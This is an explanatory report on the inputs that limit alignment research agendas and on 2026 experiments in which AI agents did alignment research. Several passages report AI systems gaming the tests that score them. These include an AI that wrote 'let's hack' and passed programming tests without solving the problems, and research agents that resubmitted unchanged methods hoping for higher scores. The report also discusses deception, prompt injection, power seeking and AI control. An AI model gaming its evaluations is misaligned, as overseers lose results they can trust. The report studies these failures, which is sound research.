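# What limits each alignment research agenda: researcher hours, new ideas or other inputs

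## What does alignment research need in order to advance?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, cites a common definition that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behavior. It adds that nobody can yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, and that much of the field therefore uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

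Systems already fall short of that. A chatbot trained to win its users' approval can learn to flatter them and repeat their opinions. Casper and Mindermann describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in the tests that scored its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and turned in code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The larger worry is about systems that outperform the people checking them, because errors of this kind would be much harder to catch.

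Alignment research consists of several agendas, each a line of research with a shared goal and methods, and they differ greatly in size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on adjusting models' behavior through training. It lists 57 outputs under red teaming and six under debate, two kinds of work explained below. The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are rough. Still, agendas this different are unlikely to be limited by the same thing. One may lack staff, while another may have plenty of staff but no good ideas about what to try next.

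### The main agendas

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. A language model's reasoning emerges from training, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Some break a model into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and test the description by intervening on the component. Others build simpler, less ambitious tools, such as a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs that it is lying.

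Scalable oversight covers methods by which weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. It is needed because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique, which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) concedes that this technique assumes the raters can tell good work from bad. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

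A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can study that flaw. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice play a similar role. In closely related work on "emergent misalignment", researchers train models on one narrow antisocial task and find that the models then misbehave in many unrelated ways.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Red teaming means attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also funds outside research, describes the purpose of this work as turning conceptual challenges into tasks that researchers can measure.

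Safety post-training changes a model's behavior after pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, when the model learns from a large amount of text. A developer might use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or stop flattering its users. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* includes training for consistency without human labels and reward models (the automated graders used in training) that are harder to exploit.

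AI control aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* pairs this with the aim of designing systems that do not attempt such actions.

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what aligned agents are and how anyone could guarantee alignment. Some researchers look for precise definitions of notions such as agency. Others try to prove that a safety procedure would meet a given specification if it had enough good data and training time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* seeks formal guarantees for oversight methods, along with proofs that some guarantees are impossible.

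### Five inputs

All of these agendas draw on the same five inputs, in very different proportions.

Researcher hours are the time of skilled people who write code, run experiments, check results and work through proofs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a case where these hours are scarce. Public benchmarks already exist for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a researcher can measure whether a fix works. Progress is still slow because a person has to propose a method, run the experiment, check that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's general abilities, and then repeat the process.

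New ideas are the concepts, formalizations and methods that a field does not yet have. A formalization turns a vague concern into a question precise enough to settle by proof, measurement or experiment. Debate, for example, needs a new idea to solve the obfuscated arguments problem. In some versions of the game, a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the honest side cannot feasibly find the flaw. UK AISI expects that, without a solution, debate will not converge even to approximate honesty. Running more debates of the same kind would not remove the problem, so somebody has to devise a version of the game that avoids it.

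Experiment compute is the processor time used to train and test models. Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data looks like a strong safeguard, but Casper and Mindermann warn that experiments on it can be expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. A researcher with a dozen good filters to compare may have enough compute to test only two.

Human data consists of people's ratings, demonstrations and measured performance. OpenAI used about 20,000 hours of human feedback for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, shows a shortage of human data. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five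 of them and estimated the rest.

Frontier model access means being able to run, inspect or retrain the most capable models. Most of these belong to companies, which decide what access outside researchers get and for how long. When METR revised its measurements, it produced new figures for only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some of these gaps did little harm because the models had never been near the frontier, but outside evaluators can't count on losing access only to models like those.

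### Which input is binding

An agenda's binding input is the one that would speed it up most if more were available now. Hours and processors have no common unit, so the fairest way to compare inputs is to consider what ten percent more of each would do with the others held fixed. This works tolerably for researcher hours, compute, data and access, but badly for ideas, because nobody knows what ten percent more insight would look like. That difficulty probably causes some of the disagreement over which agendas lack ideas.

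An agenda is labor-limited when it mainly lacks skilled hours for work that people already know how to specify. It is insight-limited when it mainly lacks a concept, formalization or method that nobody yet knows how to specify. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives examples of both. An engineer could immediately start training a sparse autoencoder (a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable features) on a chosen layer with given settings, because that work is already specified. Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it, and to be confident that the test measures the right thing, requires new ideas before an engineer has anything to implement.

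The input that limits research can differ from the one that costs the most, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year on processors and $600,000 on three researchers, and the processors often stand idle because nobody has the next experiment ready. A fourth researcher would help immediately, but more processors would not.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to what limits an agenda. Timing a professional on an eight-hour task takes money and patience but no new ideas, yet METR still lacked those timings for most of its long tasks. The hardest problem in an agenda may barely affect this year's progress if researchers still have plenty of useful work that doesn't depend on solving it.

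The limiting input can also change. If the laboratory above had enough researchers, its processors would be fully used and compute would become the constraint. Sometimes the shortage is largely outside research. Casper and Mindermann consider the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and say that progress is limited partly by a lack of standardization, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

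### From conceptual and applied research to automated researchers

Alignment researchers were debating a similar division before AI agents could do any of the work. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021), a contributor to the online AI Alignment Forum, divided the field's research into two clusters. Conceptual research clears up confusion about matters such as deception and power-seeking, and looks for approaches to the problems it uncovers. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. adamShimi insisted that the field needed both. If only conceptual research succeeded, people would know what to do but be unable to do it in time. Applied success alone would make them good at building and understanding models, but without a principled grasp of how to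 steer them or what to be careful of.

According to adamShimi, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to conceptual research, was practically the whole field in 2014. By 2021, applied research had far more people, publications and prestige than conceptual research. Applied research used skills that universities teach, and researchers could publish it at machine learning conferences. Conceptual research depended on the few newcomers who had read the forum long enough to find their way around.

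Commenters had trouble with the boundary between applied and conceptual research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked where to put software experiments that tested ideas from outside mainstream machine learning. The answer was that the split applies to pieces of research, not researchers, so the experiments count as applied and the thinking behind them as conceptual. Bensinger suggested two axes instead, one running from existing kinds of AI to novel ones and the other from whiteboard work to coding.

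Neither scheme identifies the scarce input, because both sort research by method or subject. A theorist with a clear proof strategy may need only time to carry it out, so that piece of conceptual research is limited by researcher hours. An experimenter who cannot say what would count as deception in a model needs a new concept, even though the research is applied.

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in *Alignment MVP* that progress was "mostly bottlenecked by talent" because his colleagues had many more promising ideas and projects than people to pursue them. He proposed building a minimal viable product for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines can work faster than people and try more things in parallel. Leike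 also found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with a good one, so a laboratory could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. With research automated, laboratories could make more progress on alignment by spending more money on compute.

In the terms used here, Leike was describing a labor-limited field. He assumed that people, perhaps with AI help, could recognize a good alignment proposal when they saw one, but not that they would have any fundamentally new ideas themselves. Much of the later argument concerns whether people can recognize good proposals. OpenAI adopted the plan that August in a statement by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who set the goal of making faster and better alignment progress than humans can. They acknowledged that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with engineering a better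 training signal, and that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use.

By July 2023 OpenAI had a team for this, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and using it to do the rest. Joe Carlsmith later adopted Leike's term in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and set the bar at the level of top human experts or above.

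### Why the question became practical in 2026

When Leike made his proposal, he thought AI was nowhere near outperforming people at alignment research. His claim about talent was hard to test because nobody could add a great deal of skilled labor and see what happened. That changed as agents learned to handle longer tasks. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the length of task a model could handle rose from about three and a half minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for the latter.

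Agents also became cheap enough for a laboratory to run dozens of them. Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, built automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments. Running the underlying model cost them roughly $4 an hour per AAR, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At the AAR rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, which would buy less than six and a half hours of a person's time. The $960 excludes processor time for the experiments, and an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. Even so, the gap is large enough that a laboratory has to decide how it would use far more labor than it has ever had.

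Researchers disagree about what alignment research needs. Chen and colleagues say that work on measurable failures is still limited by researcher time, which is a reason to buy AI agents. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will become more productive as AI becomes more capable. Africa reports that three of the five agendas his team pursues have not found the right precise questions, and concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in senior researchers with good judgment about what to study. Chen and colleagues and Africa could both be right about the work they describe, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, while Africa was writing about agendas that lack a precise question to benchmark.

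## How does cheap labor change the pace of research?

At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, a lab that moves its budget from people to AI agents can buy about 37 times as many hours, but it will not get 37 times as much research. The gain depends on how much of the work the agents can do and whether more of that work can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

### Two projects of 100 days

Amdahl's law is the simplest way to work out how much cheap labor speeds up research. Gene Amdahl formulated it in 1967 for computer programs that can only partly run in parallel. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s grows, the speed-up never passes 1 / (1 − p). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. Perfect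 AI would then make the industry only about 1.4 times faster, because prototypes, physical tests and regulators would take as long as they do now.

Suppose two research projects each take 100 days. The empirical one compares ways of training flattery out of a model. It has 60 days of execution (writing code, running analyses, writing up), 25 days of waiting for experiments to finish and 15 days of conceptual work, such as deciding what to measure. Agents that do the execution ten times faster cut it to six days. The project then takes 46 days, so it is 2.2 times as fast. Even instant execution would leave 40 days, making the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

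The goal of the theoretical project is to define deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it. It requires 10 days of execution and 90 days of conceptual work. The same agents save nine days, a speed-up of 1.1 times. If conceptual work also doubles in speed, the project takes 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Doubling the speed of conceptual work would help the empirical project less, cutting it from 46 days to 38.5.

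These limits hold only if a project keeps the same steps. A commenter in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that the slowest step can hold up a process, but points out that an excellent choice of experiments can partly compensate. If better choices cut the waiting in the empirical project from 25 days to 15, the project would take 36 days, a speed-up of 2.8, which is above the earlier limit. Other delays don't get shorter when people work faster or better. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, all of which can take months.

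Amdahl's law also describes how soon one project finishes, not how many projects a team can run. In the empirical project, a person used to spend 75 days on execution and conceptual work. If agents take over all the execution and need no supervision, that falls to 15 days, so the same person could lead five projects in the time one used to take. But five projects need five times as many experiments, which means more spending on processors. The theorist's time per project falls only from 100 days to 90.

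### When labor can replace compute

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Most of the debate about AI research uses the constant-elasticity version:

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, L is labor, K is compute and a is the weight on labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input caps output. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1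 − a).

Either case is plausible for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) note that researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that researchers must eventually test the ideas in runs that use a lot of compute.

With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labor has these effects:

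| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. With a weight of 0.6 on labor, it gives the empirical project's speed-up of 2.2 and limit of 2.5. Amdahl's law is therefore a fairly pessimistic special case, in which no amount of extra labor can replace the other inputs.

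When labor and compute are complements, the ceiling on output from adding labor alone depends on how easily one can substitute for the other. Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through an example with ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Ten times the labor then raises output to 2.8 times today's level, not far from the results in the table, but the ceiling is 32 times today's output. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is only twice today's output.

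The effect of cheap labor also depends on the weight given to labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labor makes up around 70% of research and development spending in US data. AI companies spend far more of their money on processors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the labor multiplies output by 5 with a weight of 0.7, but by only 2.2 with a weight of one third.

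Using spending shares as weights assumes that companies divide their money well. For a company that minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. The ten-percent test for a binding input measures essentially the same thing. The laboratory with idle processors described earlier did not minimize its costs, so using its spending shares to find the binding input would give the wrong answer.

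A laboratory that starts out short of labor gains much more from added labor than the table suggests. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the laboratory has only a tenth of the labor that would balance its compute, the first tenfold increase in labor raises output 5.5 times, and the next raises it only 1.8 times. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes a related argument. It describes an imaginary AI company with the same compute as today's laboratories but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should expect a large number of fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more. That inference works if the elasticity is about 1. At 0.5, a balanced laboratory would produce 5.5 times less if it lost nine tenths of its labor, but only 1.8 times more if it had ten times the labor, so it is consistent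 to expect a severe loss from removing researchers and only a small gain from adding them.

The formula also assumes that ten researchers contribute ten times as much as one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising total research effort to a power no greater than 1. If that power were 0.5, ten times the effort would produce 3.2 times the progress. Extra researchers would add even less if the important insights have to come one after another.

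When experiments are waiting for compute, the quality of researchers' ideas can matter more than the number of researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a digital researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's would not be worth running, because it would compete for the same compute. That claim is too strong for agents that write code or check results, but fair for agents that only add proposals to an already full queue.

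### Why the estimates for AI companies conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and checked how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their first model measures compute as raw processing and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. Their second measures it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would mean labor and large experiments work only in nearly fixed proportions, so a million extra researchers would add almost nothing without more large experiments.

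Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that it is a good replacement for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on those experiments, apparently because they couldn't do without them. Which reading is right depends on whether researchers learn enough from small experiments, and the spending figures cannot show that.

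The data are weak too. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied that ratio of one to three to every company in every year. Being wrong by the same factor throughout would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which would make experimental compute nine times as large as training compute, not a third as large. The two figures may count different things, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about this ratio, which the whole calculation depends on.

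Evidence from the rest of the economy doesn't settle how easily labor can substitute for compute in AI research. Forethought reports that before Whitfill and Wu's work, the research group Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research and suggested looking at other industries. The usual reference is a US study by Oberfield and Raval, which puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.5 to 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cautions that this figure concerns traditional capital, not AI. How easily factory workers can substitute for machines may tell us little about how easily researchers can substitute for processors. The theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves shortages of experimental compute out of its model, so it isn't evidence on this point.

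Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. The group proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and see what they achieve. Using AI labor instead of people would make the test cheaper. A survey would be cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill likewise think that existing arguments rest on shaky data and that experiments are the best way forward.

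### What happened to finished output in software

Software developers have had cheap AI labor for longer than most researchers, and their work has a visible end product. Self-reports are not a reliable measure of the gains. Cunningham and colleagues found speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about four times in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. They consider the sizes of these speed-ups hard to interpret.

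Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

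Comparing 180% with 30% is a little unfair because agents that work alone can add commits but cannot publish releases. Agents that work alongside the developer, which allow a cleaner comparison, raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29% more releases, while the effects of OpenAI's and GitHub's equivalents on releases were indistinguishable from zero.

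Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a chain of production functions, one for each step after coding. Each function combines the previous step's output with human effort such as review. The best fit to the autocomplete data has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous step's output. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output to only about 1.6 times its original level. They present this as suggestive, since the model is highly stylized and has to match only five figures. The model also holds human effort at later steps fixed, although developers who write code faster can use the saved time to review it.

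Agents exceeded that limit. Developers who adopted the kind that works alongside them changed almost 2.9 times as many files, probably because the agents did some of the later work themselves. The low elasticity applies when people handle the output of a tool that only completes lines of code, and it stops applying to a step once AI takes over that step. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some of the remaining bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people do because AI is not yet good at them. Those bottlenecks could disappear fairly soon, but the difficulty of finding users may last longer. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

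*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure inside one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double, within a year, their merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check. The study tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09, but not all of that increase was due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the study's main estimate is a factor of 1.46, and some other methods give lower estimates. The paper treats even this as an upper bound for the industry, because the company encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on the tools.

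Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled most of the gap. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses slower damage such as code that nobody understands. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

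### From software to research

Both studies give good reason to distrust counts of early output. A laboratory whose agents run ten times as many experiments may finish only slightly more research if people still have to check and interpret every result. Checking may already be starting to limit AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in more than 2,000 open repositories of AI research and development code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. Among contributors whom the study classes as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

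However, the elasticity of 0.25 can't be used in the table above to forecast alignment research, because it relates code to the human effort needed to turn code into software, while Whitfill and Wu's estimates relate labor to compute.

The studies also don't show how much the extra output was worth. He et al. state that their checks cannot establish the value of the added code. This would be an even bigger problem in research, where one result can matter more than several hundred others. The number of alignment papers could rise by 30% with no progress on the main problems, or stay flat while the field advanced quickly.

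Software data also include little of the work in the theoretical project, because most developers in these studies probably knew roughly what they wanted to build. Demirer and colleagues think their framework could extend to design work and the first idea for a feature, with AI proposing candidates and people choosing among them, but they did not measure either. Their results therefore provide evidence about the 60 days of execution in the empirical project, but almost none about the theorist's 90 days.

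The 60, 25 and 15 days above are invented, so applying this to a real agenda requires finding out how its researchers divide their time. Time records from alignment teams would be the best source. The survey that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would be quicker. It should ask the people running each agenda about extra researchers and extra compute separately. Their answers would only be informed guesses, but a theory group and a red-teaming group would probably give very different ones.

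## What happened when AI agents were given research to do?

In 2026, two teams working with Anthropic gave AI agents research to do and measured the results, once on a problem in scalable oversight and once on ten known failures of language models. Both times, the agents made much more progress than the human researchers in the comparison. A group led from Princeton gave similar agents open research questions with no score to improve, and the people who knew those questions best rejected the agents' answers.

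### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked on a small version of the scalable oversight problem, in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. The weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The strong model may end up no better than the weak one, but if training goes well, it becomes more accurate, because even noisy labels can bring out abilities it already had.

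The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), which comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the student's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the student's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

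The 2023 experiments often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks when the student was large, but only about a tenth when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues chose this harder kind of task. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would mean 64.6% accuracy in the example above. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, which would mean 79.4% accuracy. The agents' model use and processor time cost about $18,000.

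Each agent had a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

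The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 probably exaggerates the difference between agents and people. The two researchers tuned methods that others had published, while the agents could invent their own. The agents also had many more hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid people, that would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' total cost. The agents achieved much more for similar money, but nobody tried paying people that much to look for new methods.

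Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was surest about, then continued more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and scored 0.78. The agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

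The agents made the most progress when they started in different directions. Wen and colleagues gave each agent its own deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another team of nine agents received no directions. They soon settled on a few kinds of method, such as training a model on its own predictions, and made much less progress. Even so, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the undirected team's final score was almost three times the human score. Anthropic takes the results as a hint that many varied ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas will work. The comparison between directed and undirected agents is based on one team of each kind.

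More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered again, and many that sounded reasonable did not work. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it made agents run full experiments before they had done a quick test of an idea's premise. These observations come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.

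A method that works on one dataset may only exploit some quirk of that dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but hurt performance in programming, because it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

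The hardest test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. One of the agents' methods raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it was the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 has apparently not had a production test. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's own judgments badly, since they asked only for a bare choice between A and B. They also concede the agents' ideas tend to depend on the particular data and models the agents worked with. A lab that wanted the same gain on its own models might have to repeat the search on them, where each attempt uses far more compute.

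### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more cautiously titled version of the paper discussed earlier, describes a broader experiment with stricter checks. AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures with public benchmarks partly for safety, because an agent's errors could go unnoticed in research that is hard to check, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns.

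For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five AARs worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and a ranking of earlier attempts, chose a method and wrote a short paper on it. An automated monitor checked the code. The AAR then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The AARs had to write their papers before they saw the scores, so they could not make up a justification afterwards. The rules also barred them from using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

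A method's score was the share of the safety gap it closed, where the gap is the distance from the untrained model's benchmark score to a perfect score. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, and a method that made no improvement on one of them would score zero.

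The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Failure | Behavior the AARs tried to remove | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model itself treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
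| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
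| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each of these figures is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues warn that they are biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

Tests the AARs had not been aiming at give better evidence. On a benchmark the AARs never saw, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

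The training lowered scores on a test of following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues had a check to reject methods that harmed a model's general abilities, but it used so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Extra hours also brought diminishing gains. On average, the first quarter of a search produced about 80% of the final score. The later gains may have been worth even less than they appeared. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, too few to tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

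Some agents tried to game the scoring. A monitor that read the agents' records after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). None of the 39 became a reported result. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had also gamed their scorer, in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

### How 28 researchers did on the same problems

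Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AAR method beat the best human idea. The AARs took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

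The AARs' lead over human ideas varied a good deal. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, while the AARs closed 67%. On deception, Anthropic reports that human ideas closed 20% on average, while the AARs averaged 85% across several runs. But the best human idea for deception did much better than the human average, and the AARs' best method beat it by only about 20%.

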